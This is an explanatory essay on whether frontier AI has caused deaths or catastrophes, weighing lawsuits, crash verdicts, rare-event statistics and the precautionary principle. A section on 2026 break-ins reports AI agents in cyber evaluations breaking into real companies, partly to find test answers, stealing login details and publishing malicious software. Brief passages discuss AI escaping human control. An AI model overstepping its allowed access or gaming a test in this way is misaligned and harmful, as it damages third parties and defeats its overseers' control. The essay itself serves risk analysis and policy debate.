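State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These complaints are allegations, not official findings. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were not, and they might win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

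### Why one suicide is hard to attribute

Suicide usually has several causes. A chatbot could be one of them even if the person was already ill, but the earlier illness makes it harder to know whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of what the chatbot produced and how the person replied, but they cannot show what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently or if there had been no chatbot.

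Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. If 100 million Americans use chatbots, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year at the ordinary American rate of about 14 per 100,000 people. Many would probably have mentioned their distress to a chatbot, so a troubling conversation shortly before a death is, on its own, weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. The evidence is stronger if the chatbot encouraged the suicide or discouraged the person from seeking help.

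Studies of whole populations could show whether chatbots cause additional deaths, but national suicide totals are too crude to do so. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots caused 500 of those deaths, they would raise the total by only about 1 per cent. The total rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatbots might also prevent some suicides, and national totals would show only the net effect.

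People in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so comparing heavy users with other people would not show whether chatbots cause harm. Researchers need a change that users did not choose. Character.AI provided one in October 2025, when it announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. A study could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban. Deaths at those ages are probably too few to reveal a modest effect, so hospital visits for self-harm would be a better measure. If many teenagers moved to another chatbot, the study might still miss the harm.

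A good study could establish that chatbots cause deaths without proving any one family's case. Let *R* be the suicide rate among people who had a certain kind of conversation, divided by the rate among otherwise similar people who did not. If *R* is above 1, the share of deaths in the first group that the conversations caused is:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

If *R* is 1.5, one-third of the deaths, or 50 out of 150, would not have happened without the conversations. But the probability that this is true of any particular death is only one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in civil court, so all 150 families would lose if they had only the statistics. The statistics alone could prove a case only if *R* exceeded 2, though a family could combine a lower *R* with evidence from the chats.

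Juries sometimes attribute psychological harm to software. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The case involved neither a chatbot nor a death, so it is only indirect evidence of how the suicide cases might end.

### Deaths with a clearer cause

Physical accidents are easier to attribute. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. This is only an allegation, but doctors know what can happen when someone stops taking anti-seizure drugs. If the chat log contains the schedule and she followed it, her parents should find causation easier to prove than the parents of a suicidal teenager.

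There are already official findings and a verdict on AI in cars. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

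In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third at fault for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, killed a bystander, Naibel Benavides. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

Neither case involved a frontier model. The cases show that AI has contributed to a death, but they are poor evidence about chatbots, which do not steer vehicles.

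### The 2026 break-ins

The evidence about break-ins is much less disputed, because the companies disclosed most of them. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of hacking skills, when agents that could not solve their tasks searched other companies' systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or services.

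Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most damaging incident, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model stole login details and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later.

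Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. The public list may well be incomplete, since victims can be unaware of incidents and developers can miss them in their own records.

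Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Because this happened in the institute's own tests, the case does not depend on a developer's admission. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's incident.

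These incidents did real but limited harm. Intruders took private data and login details, and the victims had to investigate and repair their systems. No published account mentions an injury. The incidents were also near misses if they could easily have ended worse. Hugging Face distributes models and data to developers around the world, so a different intruder with the same access might have tried to tamper with those downloads. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers and had no apparent reason to do that, but OpenAI still calls the incident a "warning shot".

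The malicious software is a clearer near miss. The model had not selected the 15 systems that ran the software, and only the hosting site's security stopped it from spreading further. One of Anthropic's other incidents is more reassuring, because the model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real.

Developers had switched off some safeguards for these tests, and Anthropic states that the protections on its released models would have blocked what happened. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence about the products customers use, but they strongly suggest that testing itself is dangerous. A financial requirement that began only at a model's release would not cover that danger.

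### What capability tests measure

Government testers also examine what harm a model could do if someone misused it. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models compromised this one, modelled on a hardened company network, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

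The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that the models can carry out a difficult attack under those conditions, but not how often anyone will attempt one or how much damage would follow. A rough formula for the number of successful attacks is:

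attacks = attempts × share that get past safeguards × share that then succeed

If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year to use a model for such an attack, 1 per cent got past its safeguards, and 20 per cent of those succeeded against a defended network, there would be two successful attacks a year. If better safeguards stopped all but 0.1 per cent of attempts, there would be one every five years, although the model's test score would be the same. A test like the institute's gives information only about the success rate of attempts that get past the safeguards, and probably overstates it because real companies defend themselves.

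Tests of biological knowledge are less direct evidence of harm because, even if a model gives correct laboratory advice, a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

A high score therefore means that harm can no longer be ruled out on the grounds that the model is not capable enough, but it is not evidence that harm has happened. The break-ins provide evidence that the tests cannot, because the models used their skills against real companies that nobody had asked them to attack.

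### Three meanings of "no deaths"

AI has caused deaths, if the term includes the software in cars. Nobody knows whether chatbots or other frontier models have caused any. Dozens of people allege that ChatGPT contributed to a death or injury, and OpenAI denies causing the deaths that have come before the courts. A careful opponent of new duties should therefore say it is unproven that frontier models have caused deaths, rather than claim that they have caused none.

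No court appears to have found a frontier AI developer responsible for a death, although one did find Tesla responsible. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence that frontier developers' products are safe, because the first prominent suit was filed only in October 2024 and ended in a settlement. A verdict in San Francisco could be the first such finding.

Frontier AI has not caused any single event that meets the mass-casualty standard in SB 53 (more than 50 deaths) or the ARCH Act (at least 100), which is the point that matters most for catastrophe insurance. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, and ChatGPT's role is in dispute. But the ARCH Act adds up separate deaths over a year, so a chatbot that caused 500 extra suicides a year across the United States would pass the act's threshold without any single disaster.

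## What the absence of mass deaths can prove

No frontier model has caused a mass-casualty event, and opponents of special financial requirements infer that the risk of one must be low. They assume, without saying so, that a dangerous technology would probably have caused a disaster by now. Whether that is true depends on how large a risk they want to rule out and how long people have been exposed to the technology.

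### When missing evidence counts

Someone who looks round a kitchen and sees no elephant can be certain that there isn't one. Someone who sees no termites has learned very little, because termites live inside the walls. In general, a missing observation is evidence to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

P(no catastrophe so far, if the risk is low) / P(no catastrophe so far, if the risk is high)

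A ratio of 16 is fairly strong evidence that the risk is low, but a ratio of 1.04 barely supports that conclusion.

The ratio also depends on whether people would have noticed the deaths. Nobody would overlook a hundred deaths in one attack, although investigators might miss a model's part in it if the attacker had destroyed the computer. Deaths scattered across a country are easier to miss. Suicides linked to chatbots, for example, are hard to count. The absence of known mass deaths is therefore better evidence about sudden disasters than about harm that builds up one person at a time.

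### Three or four quiet years

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the industry has had about four years of mass use without a catastrophe. Someone who considers the earliest models too weak to count might start a year later and get three. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

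The table applies this to four years. In the last column, an observer at first considers the risk in that row and a risk of 0.01 per cent a year equally likely, and then learns that nothing happened.

| Yearly risk | Chance of four quiet years | Observer's belief in this risk afterwards (50 per cent before) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 41 per cent | 29 per cent |
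| 10 per cent | 66 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 96 per cent | 49 per cent |

Four years without mass deaths are strong evidence against an annual risk of 50 per cent, but they barely help distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk. If those two lower estimates were equally likely at the start, the probabilities after four years would be about 49 per cent for the larger and 51 per cent for the smaller. Each further year without mass deaths multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller estimate by only 1.01, so it would take 70 years for it to become twice as likely as the larger, and about 300 for it to become twenty times as likely.

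Expected claims on a $20 billion policy are $200 million a year if the annual risk is 1 per cent and $2 million if it is 0.01 per cent. An insurer whose only evidence was the years without mass deaths could not tell which figure to use.

Statisticians also use the formula to find the largest annual risk that the record does not rule out. By convention, they reject a value of *p* if it would produce a record with no mass deaths less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of 63 per cent a year after three years without mass deaths and 53 per cent after four.

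The 63 per cent limit shows only that three years is a short time, not that the risk is anywhere near 63 per cent. A new brand of toaster would get the same limit after three years without causing mass deaths, but nobody worries about it because people know how toasters work and what they can do. Anyone who thinks AI is as safe as a toaster, or far more dangerous, needs a reason other than this limit.

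Engineers in the chemical industry often have to estimate the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* summarises a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman that found 13 ways to do it. Simple methods can give widely different estimates. After four years without a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a disaster and one without, gives a risk of 1 in 6 a year. Counting half a disaster in four years gives 1 in 8, and neither estimate uses any information about AI.

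### Surgeons and self-driving cars

If something has not happened in *n* trials, and *n* is above about 30, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability *p* is about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three. (It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.) With three years of data, the rule gives a useless limit of 100 per cent.

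Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above 5 per cent, and 5 per cent would still be a terrible rate for routine surgery. Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

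The rule is deliberately pessimistic, which causes problems when people compare or combine risks, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose a new operation has been done 30 times and an old one 3,000 times, both without a death. The rule's upper limits on the risk of death are 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so the new operation looks a hundred times more dangerous. A comparison of AI with an older industry could go wrong in the same way.

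Self-driving cars show how much experience it takes to demonstrate that something is safe. In 2016 Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own without killing anyone. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so 1.3 million miles of ordinary human driving would also pass without a death about 99 per cent of the time. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles would be enough. If *R* is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and *C* is the confidence required, the number of miles is:

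*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before people bought them.

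*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage, including the many precautions taken in building it. A better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The paper still finds strong safety claims hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. This is a bigger problem for AI, because nobody understands a frontier model nearly as well as engineers understand brakes.

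Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is below 1 per cent would take 299 years without one.

Counting uses instead of years makes the risk per unit look tiny without making the next year any safer. Suppose people have used AI a trillion times without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk per use is at most 3 in a trillion. But if use doubles every year, people will use AI roughly another trillion times in the next year, and at 3 in a trillion they should expect three catastrophes.

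### Are the past and the future alike?

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists independent trials and a constant probability among the conditions for the rule of three. Those assumptions are reasonable for a surgeon who keeps doing the same operation, but frontier developers replace their models several times a year, let them do more without supervision and connect them to more of the systems people depend on.

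Four years without mass deaths can be equally likely whether the risk is rising or falling. Suppose the risk was 0.1 per cent in the first year and tripled every year after that, to 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7 per cent. The chance of four years without mass deaths is then 96 per cent, the same as with a constant risk of 1 per cent a year. If the tripling continues, the risk is 8.1 per cent in the fifth year and 24.3 per cent in the sixth. If the four risks had instead come in reverse order, as if safeguards had been improving faster than the models, the chance of four years without mass deaths would still be 96 per cent. But the risk in the fifth year would be about 0.033 per cent, roughly 240 times lower than in the first case.

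In the AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's later models broke into a network that an earlier one never could, so at least one ingredient of the risk has changed. Years in which no model could do this are weak evidence about years in which some can. The past record is more useful as evidence about people. If few tried to use AI for mass murder in the past four years, that is some evidence about how many will try in the next four, whatever the models can do.

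### Near misses and accident precursors

Counting deaths is a slow way to learn about safety because deaths are rare. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND study on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead. Seat belts and air bags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and self-driving cars will still have them. With crashes as the measure, about a million miles without one would be enough, and a hundred cars could cover that distance in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this works only if the cars drive in the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

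The nuclear industry does something similar. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied incidents at American reactors and estimated, for each one, the chance that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core. An incident with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 is called a precursor. To do this, analysts list the safeguards that were still working and use maintenance records to estimate how often each one fails. If the estimates for a group of incidents are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, then:

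expected number of accidents = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

If ten incidents each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a meltdown, the expected number of meltdowns is 0.01. Regulators can track this figure to see whether the risk is rising or falling, without waiting for a meltdown.

Precursors help only if somebody acts on them. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators noticed and closed the line in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators took more than two hours to notice, and part of the core melted. In 1974 a United crew misread approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but not TWA's, and six weeks later a TWA crew misread the same instructions and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. American pilots can now report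 such mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and usually escape a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it promptly.

People can also mistake a near miss for good news. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. On several of those flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and managers took the safe returns as a sign that the damage was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, heard estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight that ranged from about 1 in 100 (engineers) to 1 in 100,000 (managers). The damaged seals were much better evidence of the risk than the 24 safe flights, which could not show which estimate was right because a run that long would happen 79 per cent of the time even at 1 in 100.

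The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 can serve as precursors too. Suppose there are ten a year, and each becomes a catastrophe only if the agent reaches a system that people's lives depend on, disrupts it, and isn't stopped before people die. If each step has a 1-in-10 chance once the previous one has happened, the expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 1/1,000, or 0.01 a year. If each step has a 1-in-5 chance, the expected number is 0.08 a year. A nuclear analyst can estimate such probabilities from decades of records on pumps and valves, but for AI they are guesses. They may also rise together, because an agent clever enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

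Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends breaking up the risk of human extinction in much the same way, by separately estimating the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than people, the chance that it pursues the wrong goals, and the chance that it then wipes people out. Each step has some precedent. Programs already beat people at chess and Go, existing models sometimes misbehave, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. Estimating the steps separately is better than making no estimate, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Estimates of 50, 20 and 10 per cent multiply to 1 per cent, and halving each one reduces the result to 0.125 per cent. The last step also has the weakest precedent, because those species had no way to switch humans off, whereas people might be able to switch off an AI.

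A lack of near misses can be informative even when a lack of disasters is not. Suppose a kind of catastrophe normally comes after about 100 near misses and has a 1 per cent risk of happening each year. There should then be about one near miss a year, and the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 2 per cent. Opponents of special duties would therefore have a much stronger argument if they could show that nobody had come close to a certain kind of disaster, rather than just that it hadn't happened. They can no longer argue this about agents breaking into other companies' computers. They might be able to argue it about biological weapons, if failed attempts reliably came to light. The argument would not help with Weil's example of a system that behaves well until it can escape human control, because that danger might produce no near misses.

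### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Nobody could look back on human extinction, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people will therefore underestimate such risks. Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a certain period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. There is then a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption with survivors. So people survive in 55 per cent of possible histories, and only 1 in 11 of those includes an eruption. Survivors who took their own past as typical would put the risk at about 9 per cent, which is 5.5 times too low. Ćirković and colleagues would put no confidence in estimates based on the past for an event that nobody could survive. The paper is mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids.

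Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised the same worry about events that could destroy the planet. They proposed to avoid the problem by using evidence about when habitable planets form instead of how long life on Earth has lasted.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas says he thinks the worry is a mistake. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would be alive whatever happened on Earth. Jill sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time and sensibly concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth, so he should conclude the same. Jack could not have observed his own extinction, but what he should believe depends on the evidence he has, not on the evidence he might have had.

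Ćirković and colleagues correctly calculate that, among histories with survivors, eruptions are rarer than the true risk would suggest. But survival is also evidence of a low true risk, which their calculation leaves out. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so someone with a long record can estimate the risk from the observed frequency, just as they would estimate a coin's bias from many flips.

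If 1,000 planets each have a 50 per cent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each have a 1 per cent risk, about 63 of the first group and 961 of the second will still be inhabited after four years. Survivors in both groups will have seen four years without extinction, which is the point Ćirković's side stresses. But the safer planets that are still inhabited outnumber the dangerous ones by about 15 to 1, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet this is has good reason to think it is a safer one. Thomas's argument is stronger, although philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence.

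The dispute matters little for AI. It does not affect disasters that kill a hundred people, or even a million, because many witnesses would survive. For extinction, suppose we start with even odds between an annual risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.01 per cent. On Thomas's view, four years of survival shift those odds to 49 to 51, while on the opposing view they stay at 50 to 50. The two views differ noticeably only when the risks considered are very high. Thomas also accepts that there is little evidence about the risk of a new kind of catastrophe.

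### Forecasts that failed

Years without a catastrophe are evidence against forecasts that one was likely. Anyone who said in 2022 that there was a 90 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 gave only a 10 per cent chance to what happened, and should be less confident now. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar point in August 2025 when he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He was disputing the forecast that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, several companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another.

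That was fair evidence against a runaway lead by the summer of 2025, but not against other routes to disaster. The agent break-ins a year later involved models from four competing companies. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks acknowledged the situation could change.

John Mueller, a political scientist, argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) that AI is the latest subject of an old habit of alarmism. H. G. Wells thought the end of everything was near. In 1979, the prominent scholar Hans Morgenthau believed nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, but the Cold War then ended almost without a shot.

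The list is a reason to discount confident prophecy in general, but it leaves out warnings that came true, such as those from the engineers who opposed launching *Challenger*. Some disasters also don't happen because people take the warning seriously. And there were near misses with nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Morgenthau was wrong to call war inevitable, but the peace that followed doesn't prove that the risk was small.

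A failed forecast counts most against the person who made it. Suppose an observer thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, where half of a good forecaster's alarms come true and only 1 in 20 of a bad forecaster's do. After three false alarms, the chance that the forecaster is good falls from 50 to 13 per cent, and the chance that the next alarm is right falls from 28 to 11 per cent. The observer should trust the forecaster much less, but an 11 per cent chance of a catastrophe would still be alarming. Something Wells wrote is no reason to apply this calculation to an AI researcher.

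The motives behind the warnings are another reason for doubt. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic talk feeds a cycle of hype and helps the industry attract investment. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that such talk has made the companies richer, but thinks many of their employees sincerely believe it. His main objection is that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine, even a hostile one, would kill everyone. This is a stronger objection than the absence of mass deaths so far, because it concerns how the disaster would happen. But it applies only to extinction, and Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks.

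Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Ten per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, so four years without extinction would be little evidence against his estimate. Someone who started with even odds between that risk and a risk of 0.01 per cent a year would only have moved to 47 to 53 after ten such years. Mueller complains that if people survive the next ten years, those who gave a 10 per cent chance of doom will be able to boast that they were 90 per cent right.

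The complaint is justified for a single forecast. A series of forecasts can show that someone overestimates risk, but this takes a long time. If a forecaster gives each of 29 independent disasters a 10 per cent chance, and those estimates are right, there is still almost a 5 per cent chance that none of them happens. A quicker test is to ask forecasters what they expect to see before a catastrophe, and by when. Someone who thinks that an AI system might escape human control by 2036 could predict how many agents will break out of their test environments in 2027, and anyone could check the answer a year later.

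## Acting before harm is proved

Legislators who wait for proof that AI can cause a catastrophe may not get it until one happens, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about small risks. If they act sooner, they may spend money on a danger that doesn't exist, or delay something that would have saved lives. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1970s, mostly under the name of the precautionary principle. The name covers several rules, some of which require far more of governments than others.

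### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments adopted it in the 1992 Rio Declaration for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a similar rule for AI, a senator could oppose compulsory insurance because it was too expensive or wouldn't work, but not merely because nobody had proved the danger.

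A stronger version treats uncertainty as a reason to act. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Buchak (2019) states it as the principle that if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe, so a government that accepted this version would have to take serious measures, though the principle does not specify which ones.

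The third version makes whoever promotes an activity prove that it is safe. A group of scientists, officials and activists endorsed it in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. Applied to AI, it would require a developer to prove a model safe before release, and a few years without a catastrophe would not be enough proof.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Sunstein (2003) accepts that even a low risk of harm can justify regulation, but he argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation. Suppose a state wants to make frontier developers buy catastrophe insurance. The law might push users towards uninsured foreign models, or bankrupt an unusually careful laboratory. Its sponsors cannot prove that it won't, so the principle forbids the law. The principle also forbids leaving the developers alone, because that might cause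 harm too. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they look at only some of the risks. For instance, losses bother them more than missed gains, so they worry about the harm a new technology might do and overlook its possible benefits.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the third version, partly because it makes clear to companies that they must research the dangers of their products. American drug law suggests that such a rule need not paralyse anyone, since companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective and still bring dozens to market each year. A legislature can put the burden of proof on the makers of one product without applying it to every law it passes. However, frontier developers have no test for catastrophe equivalent to a drug company's clinical trial.

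### Planning for the worst case

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

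The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when it is reasonable to focus on the worst case. In his example, which Sunstein (2024) repeats in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the odds. Most people would take the second, which follows the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner recommends maximin only if there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. The threat must also be realistic. The philosopher Hopster finds that scholars in this field seem to agree on this requirement despite their other disagreements.

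Economists object that only someone with an unlimited fear of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the odds, whereas the rule is for cases where they don't. He is more worried about how people apply the rule. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions for using it, and the philosopher Jon Elster used a similar argument against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

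An AI catastrophe meets two of the conditions fairly well, because its probability is unknown and the worst outcome would be terrible. Whether people care little about the gains they would give up depends on the policy. A ban on frontier AI fails that condition because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Compulsory insurance would give up much less. If five developers each paid $200 million a year for catastrophe cover, the $1 billion total would be about 2 per cent of OpenAI's sales alone.

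Even so, maximin gives insurance very little support. It compares only the worst outcomes, and the worst outcome with insurance is still a catastrophe, though any survivors would have somewhat more money. Tokson recommends maximin and uses it to support modest safety rules like those in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. But such rules would only make a catastrophe less likely, so to defend them Tokson needs at least a rough idea of how much they would reduce the risk.

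### The expected-cost test

Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and reduces the yearly chance of a loss *L* by Δ*p*. On average it prevents Δ*p* × *L* of losses a year, so it pays for itself if:

Δ*p* > *C* / *L*

If the measure costs $1 billion a year and the loss would be $1 trillion, *C*/*L* is 0.001. The measure must therefore cut the yearly risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 1 per cent to below 0.9 per cent. The table shows how the required reduction changes with the size of the loss.

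| Loss | Cut needed to justify $1 billion a year | Share of the risk that must go, if it is 1 per cent a year | Share that must go, if it is 0.1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 percentage point | All of it | Impossible |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | One-tenth | All of it |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 percentage points | One-hundredth | One-tenth |

*C* should include only what society gives up, such as the work of the insurer's staff, the return on capital the insurer must hold in reserve, and any delay to useful products. It should exclude the part of the premium that eventually goes to victims, which only moves money to them from the developer. The real cost of compulsory insurance could therefore be well below $1 billion, provided the requirement doesn't delay anything important.

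The test doesn't require an exact probability. Sunstein recommends a similar method, breakeven analysis, for cases where officials know only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is too wide to show whether the benefits exceed the cost. Insuring frontier developers, for example, could have no benefit if insurers turned out to have no influence on safety.

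The test also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion as being as bad as a certain loss of $10 billion. Buchak would give the worse outcomes more weight. In one of her examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. With a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, squaring the 0.99 chance of avoiding it gives 0.9801, so the catastrophe gets a weight of 1.99 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That roughly halves the cut in risk needed in the $1 trillion case, to 0.05 percentage points. Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her argument applies to most potential victims of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has asked them how much risk they would accept.

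The test is least useful for human extinction, because almost any safety measure would pass it. At $1 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, so a $1 billion measure would pay for itself by cutting the yearly risk by about 1 in 8 million. A measure to speed up AI would also pass if someone thought it had a 1-in-8-million chance of preventing extinction from another cause.

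### Do the probabilities mean anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk, because nobody can justify them. Car insurers can base their estimates on past accidents, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood. No comparable theory exists for AI risk, which depends on future inventions and political decisions, so in their view forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on.

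In a tournament held in late 2022, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent.

Forecasters' track records cannot show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true odds and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet by one common scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it.

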